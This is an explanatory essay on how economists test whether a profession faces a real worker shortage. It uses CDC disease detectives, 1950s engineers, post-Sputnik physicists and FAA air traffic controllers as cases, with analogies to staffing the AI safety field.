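### The threatened dismissals of 2025

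On 14 February 2025, as the Trump administration dismissed thousands of recently hired federal workers, the EIS class of 2024 learned that termination emails would arrive that afternoon. The class of 2023 heard that its status was under review. The two classes had about 140 officers, according to The Japan Times, and only about 30 seemed safe, because the uniformed Public Health Service had hired them under different rules.

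The government backed down within days. In *Q&A*, an interview for the American Public Health Association, Meador credits the uproar over the cuts. About 700 other CDC staff did lose their jobs, according to officials quoted by Newsday (2025), rather than the nearly 1,300 first announced. A two-year training programme is highly vulnerable to such cuts because its members are always new, and new employees are the easiest to dismiss.

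A federal hiring freeze then threatened to stop the next class from starting. Since one class leaves every summer, going without a new one would have cut the programme roughly in half. CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program* reported that the health department had made an exception, and 47 new officers began in July 2025.

The EIS has nevertheless shrunk, from 172 officers in the classes of 2022 and 2023, according to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update*, to 95 in the classes of 2024 and 2025. The dismissals never happened, so they cannot explain the decline. Most of the drop in class size seems to have come before February 2025. If the classes of 2023 and 2024 together had about 140 officers that month, the class of 2024 was already some 30 smaller than the class of 2022.

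Fewer people are applying, too. In the mid-2010s, more than 500 people applied each year for about 80 places. CDC chose the class of 2025 from 340 applicants and the class of 2026 from 274. The threatened dismissals in 2025, the year the class of 2026 applied, may have put some people off, but numbers had been falling before that. CDC selected 40 officers to start in July 2026, bringing the two serving classes to about 87, and has since closed applications for the class of 2027.

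## How economists test whether a shortage is real, from 1957

Alexander Langmuir knew that the United States was short of epidemiologists because he tried to hire some and could not. Employers of engineers reported similar trouble after the Korean War began in 1950, even though engineering was adding tens of thousands of people a year. Economists wanted to know what these employers meant by a shortage, and how an outsider could check whether it was real.

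### Blank and Stigler's test

The classic test comes from the economists Blank and Stigler (1957), in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel*. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, lists the three meanings of "shortage" that they distinguished:

- There are fewer workers than some social goal requires, such as the number of teachers needed to keep classes small.
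- Employers cannot find enough workers at the current wage, which is the usual definition among economists.
- The number of workers grows more slowly than the number employers would want at the salaries of the recent past.

Blank and Stigler thought the last of these was the most natural meaning in a free labour market, and outsiders can look for evidence of it. If supply falls behind demand in this way, employers with empty posts will offer more money, so pay should rise faster than in comparable work. They should also start giving some of the work to people with less training.

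No single source covered engineers' pay for long enough, so Blank and Stigler combined several surveys. The figures below come from their appendix *Engineering Earnings* and show basic pay without overtime.

| Year | Median monthly pay | Compared with 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | $289 | 100 |
| 1932 | $235 | 81 |
| 1934 | $210 | 73 |
| 1939 | $277 | 96 |
| 1943 | $334 | 116 |
| 1946 | $392–409 | 136–142 |

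The surveys had flaws. For the earliest years, the government wrote to 173,000 engineers and got usable answers from only about a third. The higher figure for 1946 covers only members of engineering societies, who earned about 4% more than engineers in general. But errors of that size would not change the broad picture.

Engineers' pay rose by about 40% in seventeen years, but other people's rose more. Over the 25 years to the mid-1950s, engineers' incomes generally fell relative to those of the whole labour force and the main independent professions. According to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, a free-market account of the study, engineers' pay had risen less since 1939 than that of doctors, dentists, lawyers and factory workers. By Blank and Stigler's test, there was no shortage of engineers over the period as a whole.

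Even so, the profession was growing quickly. In their opening chapter, *A General View of the Technological Professions*, Blank and Stigler calculated that the number of engineers and chemists had grown 17 times as fast as the labour force between 1870 and 1950. Engineering could lose some of its pay advantage and still be a good career. The average engineer earned about $5,300 in 1950, roughly 65% more than a man with only a high-school education. Blank and Stigler put the extra cost of college, mostly four years of delayed earnings, at 25 to 30% of a high-school graduate's earnings. Many engineers did not need the degree, since about 333,000 people entered the profession in the 1940s and engineering schools produced only 192,100 graduates.

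Newspapers gave a very different impression. One Sunday issue of the *New York Times* in the spring of 1950 carried about 31 square inches of display advertisements for engineers, and one in the autumn of 1955 carried 2,248. In another appendix, *Advertisements for Engineers*, Blank and Stigler found that defence contractors had bought 86% of the space in the later issue. The government fully reimbursed these companies for the cost of recruiting, and security rules and uncertain tenure may also have made their jobs harder to fill. Other employers had hardly increased their display advertising before the middle of 1955. Advertising for engineers had also grown between 1946 and 1950, when their relative pay was falling.

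The weakest part of the test is the choice of comparable work. Most of the labour force had not been to college, and doctors and lawyers had usually studied for several years longer than engineers. Blank and Stigler admitted that they lacked long-run figures for the careers an engineering student might otherwise have chosen, but they did have starting salaries for the most recent years. New engineering graduates earned $345 a month in 1954, compared with $315 in accounting and $314 in sales, but that advantage had changed little since 1948. Folk (1966) explained in *Starting Salaries of Engineers and Scientists* that starting pay is a good indicator because new entrants can easily go elsewhere, so employers have to compete for them.

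### Arrow and Capron's reply

RAND, a research organization that did much of its work for the US Air Force, was studying the same problem. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* whether there was a shortage and in what sense there could be one. Arrow and Capron (1959) then argued in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* that posts can stay unfilled for years in a market that is working normally if demand keeps growing and pay adjusts slowly.

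Pay adjusts slowly for ordinary reasons. A company has to notice that it cannot hire at its current salary, decide to offer more, and work out how many people it wants at the new rate. Workers then have to hear about the better offers and act on them. Meanwhile, demand for workers grows again.

The argument needs only three assumptions. Let *X* be the number of unfilled posts at current pay.

1. If pay stayed the same, employers would want *g* more workers each year.
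2. When pay rises by $1,000, employers give up *b* posts and *e* more people become willing to do the work, so the rise removes *b + e* unfilled posts.
3. Employers raise pay at a rate of *kX* a year. The more posts they cannot fill, the faster they raise it, and *k* measures how quickly they react.

Growth in demand adds *g* unfilled posts a year, and rising pay removes *k(b + e)X*. Therefore:

*yearly change in X = g − k(b + e)X*

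At the start there are no unfilled posts, so pay is steady and the shortage grows by *g* a year. As it grows, pay rises faster and removes more posts. The shortage stops growing when the two terms are equal:

*X = g / [k(b + e)]*

Suppose employers want 100 more engineers every year, each $1,000 rise in pay removes 50 unfilled posts, and employers raise pay by $10 a year for each post they cannot fill. The shortage then settles at 200 unfilled posts. At that level, pay rises by $2,000 a year, which removes 100 unfilled posts a year and offsets the growth in demand. If there were no unfilled posts at first, there would be about 126 after two years and 184 after five.

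Employers could fill all 200 posts at once by raising pay by $4,000, but they would then have to keep adding $2,000 every year. In effect, they are always two years behind the pay needed to fill every post. If they reacted twice as fast (*k* = $20), they would be one year behind and have only 100 unfilled posts.

Pay would still rise by $2,000 a year, because the rate at which pay eventually rises, *g / (b + e)*, does not depend on *k*. Pay growth can therefore help to show that a shortage exists, but not how big it is. Two professions could have the same pay growth even if one had twice as many vacancies.

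Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, had already proved a more general version for many connected markets. Chemical engineers, mechanical engineers and physicists can do some of one another's work, so a pay rise for one group draws people from the others and leads employers to look for substitutes. Arrow found that pay eventually rises in all of these fields, even those where demand has not grown by itself. This is a problem for Blank and Stigler's test, because if the comparison group is too similar, the same shortage may raise its pay too, and relative pay will barely move. Comparing AI safety researchers with other AI researchers has this problem, since the same companies want to hire both.

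Arrow and Capron's reply only partly supports the claim of an engineering shortage. Their model also requires pay to rise, and engineers' relative pay had been falling for most of 25 years. The model allows for a shorter shortage after 1950, when military research was expanding, although the steady starting salaries are evidence against a large one. In September 1958, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (1958) reported that demand for new engineering graduates had fallen in a recession and that some engineers had lost their jobs, while public alarm about the shortage continued.

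A real shortage can result from delay, an idea RAND later applied to cybersecurity. If the delay comes from employers raising pay too slowly, they can shorten it themselves, and a government that pays for more training may be addressing the wrong problem.

In the model, workers respond to higher pay immediately, but in practice students need years to qualify. In *The Supply of Engineers*, Blank and Stigler compared pay across four branches of engineering and found that in the late 1930s and early 1940s students moved towards the branches where pay had risen most about two years earlier. If the delay is longer, graduates can arrive after demand has fallen, as happened to American physicists around 1970.

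### Monopsony

In a monopsony, one employer or a few can set pay, so vacancies can last indefinitely without pay rising. Neither Blank and Stigler's test nor Arrow and Capron's model accounts for this.

A town's only hospital might employ ten radiographers at $60,000 each. An eleventh would be worth $80,000 a year to it, but the nearest candidate won't come for less than $63,000. If the hospital has to pay all its radiographers the same, hiring her would cost $63,000 plus a $3,000 raise for each of the other ten, or $93,000 in total, which is more than her work is worth. The hospital would still gladly hire someone at $60,000, so it leaves the post open and complains that it can't find anyone.

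In a competitive market, another hospital would offer the radiographers more and the first would have to match it, but here nothing pushes pay up. A union or a law that set everyone's pay at $63,000 could increase hiring, because the eleventh radiographer would then add only $63,000 to the hospital's costs. Training more local people would also help, if some of them would work for $60,000.

For this reason, the Economic Policy Institute's *Why is real wage growth anemic?* argues that complaints from employers with monopsony power are not adequate evidence of a skills shortage. The institute, an American think tank that focuses on workers' pay, instead looks for occupations where few workers are available and pay is growing unusually fast. When it compared American occupations over one year, only legal occupations came close to meeting both conditions, with real pay up 3.7% and unemployment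 below 2%.

That standard is demanding, and it would miss some real difficulties in hiring. Veneri gives the example of mathematics teachers in American schools. A mathematics graduate can earn more in finance or computing, but many school systems have a single pay scale for teachers of every subject, so a head teacher might want to pay mathematics teachers more and be unable to. Posts stay open and pay does not rise, as under monopsony, but the cause is the pay scale.

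Even without such a rule, employers may resist raising salaries for recruits because their experienced staff would want raises too. Many offer hiring bonuses instead. Anyone who looks only at basic salaries could conclude that pay was flat when new recruits were getting considerably more.

European evidence fits the idea that employers have some power over pay, but doesn't prove it. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2023) compared sectors where shortages had grown quickly with those where they had grown slowly. In Germany, sectors with fast-growing shortages paid an average of €16.65 an hour, while those with slow-growing shortages paid €19.91. In Belgium, the sector where shortages grew fastest paid €17.13, compared with €18.01 where they grew slowest. These figures are levels of pay, so they cannot show whether employers raised pay when they ran short of workers. *Labour shortages,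 job quality and workers' bargaining power* (2024) addresses that question more directly, reporting that pay at the bottom of the American labour market grew rapidly as demand for workers rose, whereas shortages in Europe do not seem to have helped lower-paid workers more than others.

AI safety has some features of monopsony. Few people control its grants, and nonprofits that depend on the same funders may be slow to outbid one another. But an experienced researcher can often get an offer from an AI company, which limits how far any nonprofit can hold pay down.

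### Combining the indicators

Since pay can mislead, economists have come to use several indicators together.

| Indicator | What suggests a shortage | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Relative pay | Pay rises faster than in comparable work | Monopsony or fixed pay scales can hold it down |
| Vacancy duration | Posts stay open for longer | Pay may be too low, or hiring slow |
| Unemployment in the occupation | Few of its members are out of work | People who have taken other jobs do not appear |
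| Hours | Staff work more overtime | Overtime may simply cost less than another employee |
| Employment | The occupation grows quickly | Supply may be growing just as fast |

Veneri, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, applied three of these tests to 68 occupations for the years 1992 to 1997, when American newspapers ran many stories about shortages, especially of computer workers. To pass, an occupation needed employment growth at least 50% faster than average, pay growth at least 30% faster, and unemployment at least 30% below average. Veneri called these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

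Seven occupations passed on all three indicators, but only one, special education teachers, had a reported shortage. Their number had grown by 43.8%, their weekly earnings had risen by 24% compared with 13% for all workers, and their unemployment rate averaged 1.6% when the national rate was 5.1%. Veneri found little or no sign that employers were having trouble hiring for the other six, which included airline pilots, dental hygienists and purchasing agents. An occupation can therefore pass on all three indicators without having a shortage.

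Testing for a shortage is difficult partly because the data are poor. American surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so an unemployed programmer who last worked as a cashier is counted as a cashier. One government survey showed the number of management analysts growing by 65% between 1992 and 1996, while another showed growth of about 8%. In 1999 no government agency collected national figures on vacancies by occupation, and even a full count would include the vacancies that are normal wherever people change jobs. The Computing Research Association, which represents computer science departments and laboratories, concluded that nobody could put a meaningful number on the reported shortage of information technology workers, and also turned to indirect indicators.

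Britain's Migration Advisory Committee had to use such evidence to make decisions. The government set it up in 2007, partly to advise on which occupations were so short of workers that employers should be able to recruit more easily from outside Europe. For its first list, in 2008, the committee used twelve indicators in four groups: employers' reports of posts they could not fill for lack of skilled applicants; pay; employment, hours and unemployment; and job-centre records, including how long vacancies stayed open. An occupation generally had to pass about half of the twelve.

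As well as the score, the committee used evidence from employers and unions, partly because official occupational categories were too broad to pick out a specialty that might be scarce. It separately considered whether the job was skilled and whether immigration was a sensible response, since employers might do better to raise pay or train people.

Requiring only half the indicators helps jobs on fixed pay scales, which could qualify even if their pay had not risen. But it could also help an employer with monopsony power that preferred not to pay more. Even with several indicators, the committee still had to find out why pay was flat, and taking evidence from both sides was a reasonable way to do so.

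AI safety has no occupational category in official statistics, so the statistical half of this method is hardly available. METR's offer of up to $503,000 does not establish a shortage either, since a high salary may have been high for years. Several organizations could make a useful start by publishing what they offered new recruits each year, including bonuses, and how long each post stayed open.

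### Quality, and work nobody pays for

All these indicators treat a filled job as a success. Veneri points out that when workers are plentiful, employers get used to a certain calibre of recruit. As the market tightens, they may have to accept people they would once have rejected. These employers still experience a shortage, even though the job counts as filled in the statistics.

Sometimes employers rearrange the work instead. When American hospitals ran short of registered nurses in the late 1980s, they asked their nurses to work more overtime and gave more tasks to nursing aides and other staff. This may be a sensible use of aides or a danger to patients. Researchers would have to measure the quality of care to find out, because employment figures don't reflect it. Similarly, an AI safety organization could fill a senior research vacancy with a weaker candidate and do poorer work as a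 result.

A deeper objection is that pay reflects only what employers will pay for. Suppose a safety inspector could prevent $1 million of damage a year to a chemical plant's neighbours, but would save the plant only $50,000. The plant will not offer more than $50,000, and a good inspector can earn $90,000 elsewhere, so it may never advertise the job. There would then be no vacancy, overtime or rise in pay, even though hiring the inspector would be worthwhile for the plant and its neighbours together.

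Blank and Stigler's first meaning of "shortage", a shortfall from a social goal, covers cases like this. *The Economics of Scientific and Engineering Manpower* (Hansen, Moser and Brown, 1967) reviews almost two decades of argument over whether there were enough scientists and engineers for private and social needs. It proposes looking at the rate of return on training, which compares what people gain from training with what it costs. Blank and Stigler had made a rough calculation of this kind when they compared engineers with high-school graduates. A high return suggests that more people should train. But like the other tests, a calculation based on earnings leaves out the damage to the neighbours, because the inspector's salary does not include it. An economist would have to estimate that damage separately.

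Advocates of a much larger AI safety field often make this sort of argument. If an AI company would bear only part of the harm its systems might do to others, it will probably employ fewer safety researchers than the public would want. Stable pay and quickly filled vacancies would then be poor evidence that the field was big enough.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how many people are needed. Advocates can inflate an estimate of social need at no expense to themselves, whereas an employer that exaggerates its needs eventually has to pay the salaries. To justify a field of 10,000 people rather than 1,100, advocates would have to explain what the extra people would do, roughly how much harm they would prevent, and why the money would not do more good elsewhere. They would also need someone to pay for the posts. In the chemical plant example, training a hundred more inspectors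 would achieve very little until the government required the plant to hire one or employed some itself.

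## Science training after Sputnik and the surplus of physicists, 1957–1975

In 1957 Blank and Stigler reported that the United States had no general shortage of engineers. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and within a year Congress approved about $1 billion for education, much of it to train scientists and engineers. American universities awarded roughly 700 physics doctorates a year around 1960 and more than twice as many by 1970. By then there were too few physics jobs, and about 10,000 people with physics doctorates left the field over the next decade.

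### "Two to three times"

Americans were already worried about Soviet training before Sputnik. Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT, who had both trained as engineers in the Soviet Union, wrote long studies of Soviet technical education at research centres that the CIA secretly helped fund. DeWitt's count suggested that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates each year as the United States. Both men warned readers about such comparisons, and Korol refused to print the two countries' figures side by side. Many Soviet students were taking correspondence courses while working full time, and one instructor might have eighty of them.

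The historian David Kaiser, in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012), traced how the ratio spread. Newspapers ran alarming headlines, and officials from the CIA and the Defense Department repeated the figure without DeWitt's warnings in speeches and to Congress. After Sputnik, physicists used it to argue for more training. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, quoted it in radio talks, although his handwritten notes on the scripts show he did not know its source.

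In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) checked the ratio against the tables in DeWitt's book, as any reader could have done. The ratio counted graduates in engineering, agriculture and health but left out physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. With agriculture and health removed and the sciences added, the two countries were nearly level. In physics alone, the United States was producing about twice as many graduates as the Soviet Union.

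Even a correct ratio would have been weak evidence of a shortage, because it compared American training with Soviet training rather than with American jobs. Registrations with the placement service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) were better evidence that physicists were in demand, since employers outnumbered applicants throughout the 1950s. But students who started a doctorate after Sputnik would not be looking for work until the mid-1960s.

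### The National Defense Education Act

President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958. The act provided nearly $8 billion in 2011 dollars and was a large change in policy, because the federal government had mostly left education to the states for a century. In its first four years it paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships, or 1,750 a year, when universities were awarding only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences together. The act also helped half a million undergraduates, mainly through low-interest loans, though Kaiser calls these awards fellowships.

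Kaiser writes that the fellowships increased the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences by 70% overnight. That figure is probably too high, because it compares the number of fellowships started with the number of doctorates completed, and some of the act's money was for other subjects, such as the study of foreign regions.

The boom had other causes. By 1954 the military and the Atomic Energy Commission were already supplying 98% of the money for basic physics research at universities, and this money supported nearly all physics graduate students. Students could also put off the draft by staying enrolled. Still, American policy as a whole seems to have mattered. Demography cannot explain the growth, because people in their late twenties were a shrinking share of the population while physics doctorates multiplied. In Britain, physics doctorates grew no faster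 than those in other subjects in the decade after Sputnik.

Training physicists on this scale took a long time. Most people who received doctorates in 1970 had spent five or six years in graduate school, and many universities first had to set up doctoral programmes. The number of universities awarding physics doctorates rose from 78 in 1960 to 148 in 1970.

| Year | Physics doctorates awarded in the United States |
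|---|---|
| About 1960 | about 700 |
| 1966 | 948 |
| 1968 | 1,325 |
| 1969–70 | 1,545 |
| 1971 (peak) | 1,600–1,700 |
| 1980 | 900–1,000 |

The counts behind these figures do not match exactly, but they show the same timing. The largest class graduated thirteen years after the act, when federal money for physics had been falling for three years.

### How the jobs disappeared

Federal support for physics research fell in real terms in 1968 and kept falling, according to Europhysics News' *More Physicists than Jobs in the USA* (1971), which summarized a report by an American Physical Society committee under Lee Grodzins of MIT. Defense Department auditors had concluded that basic research on campuses was a poor investment, and students were protesting military funding at their universities. The government was also running large deficits during the Vietnam War, and NASA's budget had been shrinking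 since the mid-1960s.

In *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970* (1971), Koch, the director of the American Institute of Physics, blamed the shortage of jobs for physicists on the simultaneous loss of openings in university teaching, federally supported research and industry. Industry hired about half as many physicists in 1970 as in 1968.

A field that has been growing quickly is very sensitive to a slowdown, as simple arithmetic shows:

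*openings per year = workforce × (growth rate + rate of loss)*

In 1967 the United States had just over 20,000 physicists with doctorates. Their number was growing by about 8% a year, and about 1% died or retired each year, so there were about 1,800 openings a year (9% of 20,000). If growth fell to 0.5%, there would be only about 300 openings, even though the total number of jobs would still be rising slightly. Grodzins's committee estimated that about 300 positions opened in 1970, 200 of them because of deaths and retirements.

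Too few physicists were retiring to make room for new ones, because most were young. *Why There Is a Job Shortage* (Gruner, 1970) estimated that 650 physicists with doctorates would die or retire between 1968 and 1973, while universities would produce 6,500 new ones. AI safety could face the same problem. A field of 1,100 people that grows by 20% a year creates 220 new posts, but it would create only 110 if growth fell to 10%.

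AIP ran a register at physics meetings to match job seekers with employers. *Supply and Demand for Physicists* (Strassenburg, 1970) gives the figures for the winter meetings. The spring figures come from Kaiser and from a history published by Optica, an optics society.

| Meeting | Job seekers | Openings | Seekers per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 1966 | 677 | 369 | 1.8 |
| Winter 1967 | 895 | 617 | 1.5 |
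| Winter 1968 | 984 | 254 | 3.9 |
| Winter 1969 | 1,285 | 234 | 5.5 |
| Winter 1970 | 1,347 | 121 | 11.1 |
| Spring 1970 | 1,010 | 63 | 16.0 |
| Spring 1971 | 1,053 | 53 | 19.9 |

The twenty-to-one ratio makes the market look worse than it was. As jobs became scarce, physicists who would once have found work through their professors started using the register, while employers who could now fill posts without it stopped using it. Even in 1967, a very good year, the register had more seekers than openings. Grodzins's committee estimated that about 3,000 physicists with doctorates were looking for about 2,000 available positions in 1970, which was still a severe surplus. About 400 of the 1,500 new graduates did not find an acceptable job.

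### Where the surplus physicists went

Most people with a physics doctorate could find some kind of work, and few were unemployed for long. Grodzins put unemployment among new doctorates at 4% in January 1971, which he considered a disaster.

At first, many stayed at universities in temporary research posts. According to Strassenburg, the share in such posts rose from 28% of the class of 1967 to 47% of the class of 1969. He suspected that departments were keeping their own graduates on until the graduates found something better. Others went abroad, including nearly 6% of the American citizens who graduated in 1970.

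The number of working physicists was about the same in 1980 as in 1970. *Physics manpower* (Alpher, Fiske and Porter, 1980) estimated that about 10,000 people with physics doctorates left physics during the decade, mainly for related sciences and engineering. The flow had gone the other way in the 1960s, when more than 3,000 people moved into American physics from other subjects and from abroad. Changes of field therefore helped to fill the shortage in the 1960s and absorbed much of the surplus in the 1970s.

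Their article also reports a survey of 273 assistant professors who had left leading departments between 1962 and 1975 without a permanent post. Three-quarters had found a new position within six months, and more than 80% were satisfied with the professional challenge of their current job. People who had been in temporary research posts in 1973 fared worse. Four years later, only about a quarter had university posts that could become permanent, and another quarter were still in temporary ones. Most would have chosen physics again, but fewer than half would recommend it to others. Both groups had held good research posts, so they may have done better than the average physicist.

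The country therefore still got some benefit from the training, because physicists who moved into medical imaging or computing were useful there. But training a physicist is an expensive way to produce an engineer, and many of the physicists had given up several years for a career that no longer existed. Universities suffered too, because hiring so few young people left them with what the National Academies called "an aging academic community".

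### What large classes did to the teaching

Kaiser also looked at whether the boom changed what physicists learned. He collected lecture notes from first-year graduate courses in quantum mechanics in the 1950s, along with each course's enrollment. When classes were about three times larger, lecturers concentrated on calculations, and the notes gave roughly a fifth as much space to interpretation, such as what the theory implies about chance and cause.

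Kaiser and several assistants then went through about 6,000 homework problems from graduate textbooks published in the thirty years after the war. In books published while enrolments were growing, about 10% of the problems asked for an answer in words, compared with nearly half in books published soon after the bust. For almost twenty years, Stanford used a true-or-false exam to qualify doctoral students. After its classes shrank by more than half, essay questions made up 40% of the exam.

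The pressure also affected research. In the 1950s Berkeley refused a permanent post to Roland Good, who was interested in the foundations of quantum mechanics. Reports on the decision described him as a productive researcher and an effective teacher, but criticized his subject for offering too few manageable problems for doctoral students.

Large classes are a plausible cause, since essays take much longer to mark. Kaiser considered whether wartime work had instead made physicists more practical, but several veterans of the wartime laboratories still taught the philosophical questions afterwards. He also considered whether courses reflected the jobs students would take, but the type of course did not match those jobs. The comparison between courses in the 1950s is stronger evidence than the change in the textbooks, which reviving interest in the foundations of quantum mechanics in the 1970s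 might partly explain. If AI safety expanded its training as quickly, its teachers might also favour problems that are easy to set and mark, although many of the field's most important questions are not.

### Freeman's cobweb model

The economist Richard Freeman explained booms and busts in technical professions with the cobweb model, named after the pattern it makes on a graph of pay and employment. He applied it to physicists in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market* (1975) and to engineers in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976).

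In the model, students choose a subject based on its current pay. When pay is high, too many enrol, and pay falls when they graduate several years later. Low pay then deters the next students, which eventually causes a shortage and pushes pay back up.

Let *n* be the percentage by which a graduating class is above or below its normal size, and *p* the percentage by which starting pay is above or below normal. Suppose that:

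1. A class 1% larger than normal lowers starting pay by 0.4%, so *p = −0.4n*.
2. When pay is 1% above normal, the next class is 2% larger than normal, so *next n = 2p*.

Putting these together gives:

*next n = −0.8n*

The combined response is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so each swing is in the opposite direction from the last and a fifth smaller. If students are more sensitive to pay, and the next class grows by 3% instead of 2%, the combined response is 1.2 and each swing is a fifth larger than the last. In this table, a normal class is 1,000 people and the first class is 100 too small.

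| Class | Graduates, combined response 0.8 | Graduates, combined response 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 900 |
| Second | 1,080 | 1,120 |
| Third | 936 | 856 |
| Fourth | 1,051 | 1,173 |
| Fifth | 959 | 793 |

The first market settles down by itself, while the swings in the second keep growing. Real swings could not grow forever, because employers would find substitutes or universities would limit places. Both assumptions about students are realistic, since *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that a 1% rise in a profession's pay increases the supply of people to it by about 2 to 3%. A fairly small error in measuring how students respond could therefore change a forecast from stability to repeated crises.

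The model fits what happened after 1970 quite well. The number of new graduate students in physics soon fell by about 20%, and the number of doctorates then fell too. Alpher and colleagues expected the number of new entrants to about equal the number of openings by the early 1980s.

It explains the bust itself less convincingly. In the example, pay falls because too many students responded to an earlier rise. But physics doctorates had been growing by 9.5% a year for about twelve years, not much faster than the 8% a year from 1920 to 1942. Demand changed suddenly around 1970. Alpher and colleagues left students' response to pay out of their forecast because research funding could change direction unpredictably, well before students could respond and graduate.

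### Do students look ahead?

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, challenged the assumption that students consider only today's pay. A student might reason that if engineering schools are full now, many graduates will be competing for jobs in four years. In the example above, some students would expect the class of 1,080 to push pay down and would choose another subject before that happened, so the next swing would be smaller.

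The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes how Ryoo and Rosen tested this with an earlier version of their model. In that model, pay depended on the number of engineers and the demand for them, and the number of new students depended on the earnings they expected over a career. Ryoo and Rosen tried different assumptions about what students based those expectations on, including current pay alone, past pay and future pay. They concluded that students looked ahead, at least in part, so enrolments should swing less than the simple cobweb model predicts.

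They also concluded that a government should not subsidize training ahead of demand unless it knows more about the future than students and employers do. In 1958 the federal government was relying on a ratio it had misread. It had one possible advantage, because it paid for most physics research and could in principle have matched the number of fellowships to its own long-term plans. But research budgets were set every year, and nobody could commit Congress to spending in 1970.

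Their findings may not apply as well to physicists. Most engineers needed only a four-year degree, and many worked in industry. A doctorate takes longer, and participants in the National Academies workshop pointed out that students would have to predict turns in demand that even economists often recognize only years later. Research grants also pay for the graduate students a laboratory needs now, whether or not there will be jobs for them afterwards.

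### How much of the bust was predictable

Grodzins's committee wrote that the reversal "could not have been reasonably predicted". Gruner, who worked at the National Science Foundation, thought people should have paid more attention to Allan Cartter's 1965 forecast that universities would soon have more than enough people with doctorates to fill their teaching posts. Cartter could forecast this because most future students had already been born. Koch replied that teaching mattered less in physics, where 55% of people worked mainly in research and development and only 22% in teaching.

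The committee admitted that it should have noticed a mismatch between specialties. About 40% of the class of 1970 had written their theses on nuclear or particle physics, which had both grown little in recent years. Particle physics had about 1,500 physicists with doctorates and more than 1,000 advanced graduate students. At least three-quarters of those students would have to find work in another field.

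Gruner's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the surplus came from the predictable slowdown in teaching. He calculated that 2,300 to 2,800 of the 6,500 people expected to earn doctorates between 1968 and 1973 would need newly created jobs outside teaching. Employers had created 2,100 to 2,300 such jobs in the previous five years, when federal research budgets were growing rapidly. If they had kept creating jobs at that rate, the surplus would have been at most about 700 people over five years. Gruner's assumptions about university hiring were optimistic, so the true figure might have been higher. But about 1,500 people with doctorates had already left physics by 1971.

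The fall in federal research money and the industrial downturn that came with it therefore probably caused most of the bust. Someone who began a doctorate in 1964 could have known that universities would not expand forever, but not that the Vietnam War would escalate, that the Pentagon would turn against basic research, or that industry would cut its hiring in the year they graduated.

Gruner also warned that universities might overreact and cause another shortage by the late 1970s. That shortage did not occur, but physics later went through another boom and bust. From 1986 the National Science Foundation warned that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. It made this projection without considering demand. Physics doctorates rose almost to their earlier peak, then fell by 26% after the Cold War ended. Congress held angry hearings about the surplus, and the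 foundation eventually dismantled the division that had made the projection.

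## Air traffic controllers since 1981: a long certification process

In August 1981, President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, roughly two-thirds of the country's total. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected to rebuild the workforce in two years, but it took about ten.

Demand for controllers is easier to foresee than demand for physicists, because it follows the number of flights. Air traffic control is also an operational role, so the FAA knows the tasks in advance and can test how well someone performs them. Even so, the FAA is short of controllers again, and record hiring is closing the gap slowly because trainees take years to qualify and many never do.

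### The strike and the retirements that followed

The controllers' union called the strike on 3 August 1981 over pay and hours. Federal employees have no right to strike, and President Ronald Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return. He dismissed those who stayed on strike and barred them from working for the FAA again, a ban that President Bill Clinton lifted in 1993.

The FAA kept aircraft flying with supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike or had come back in time, and several hundred military controllers. It also reduced the work by telling airlines to cancel about half their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports. The military controllers could start quickly because they already knew the job, but there were far too few to replace 11,000 people, so the FAA had to train beginners to fill the remaining jobs.

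Those beginners were nearly all young, and controllers can retire on a full pension after 25 years. Retirements among people hired in the early 1980s peaked in 2007, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. (The FAA's figures are for fiscal years, which begin the previous October.) A generation after the strike, the FAA had to increase hiring again to replace these retirees.

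That wave of retirements has passed, and the FAA expects only 215 controllers to retire in 2026, so the strike does not explain today's shortage. Low hiring explains it better. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (National Academies, 2025) found that between 2013 and 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers its own staffing model called for. Budget cuts brought a hiring freeze in 2013, a government shutdown stopped hiring and training for 35 days in 2018–19, and the pandemic closed the FAA's training academy for four months in 2020.

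### From application to certification

Applicants without air traffic control experience can be no older than 30, while experienced controllers can apply up to 35. Controllers usually have to retire at 56, so someone who started late would have a short career. Beginners need either a degree or a year of work experience. The FAA invites those who meet the basic requirements to take an aptitude test covering memory, arithmetic, spatial reasoning and planning.

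In *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked people who applied between 2017 and 2022. About 62% of those invited to take the test never did, and 32% of those who took it scored too low. The table shows what happened to the 9,107 who received a provisional job offer. The times at the academy and at facilities combine figures from the GAO and the National Academies.

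| Stage | Usual time | People left afterwards | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the provisional offer | – | 8,442 | 7% |
| Medical and security checks | 4–8 months on average for the medical | 4,619 | 45% |
| Taking up a place at the academy | – | 3,964 | 14% |
| Academy | 3–6 months | 2,610 | 34% |
| Training at a facility | 2–4 years | 2,258 | 14% so far |

Only a quarter of the people who received offers had certified or were still training, and some of those trainees will presumably fail too. Some 43% of those who started at the academy were already gone.

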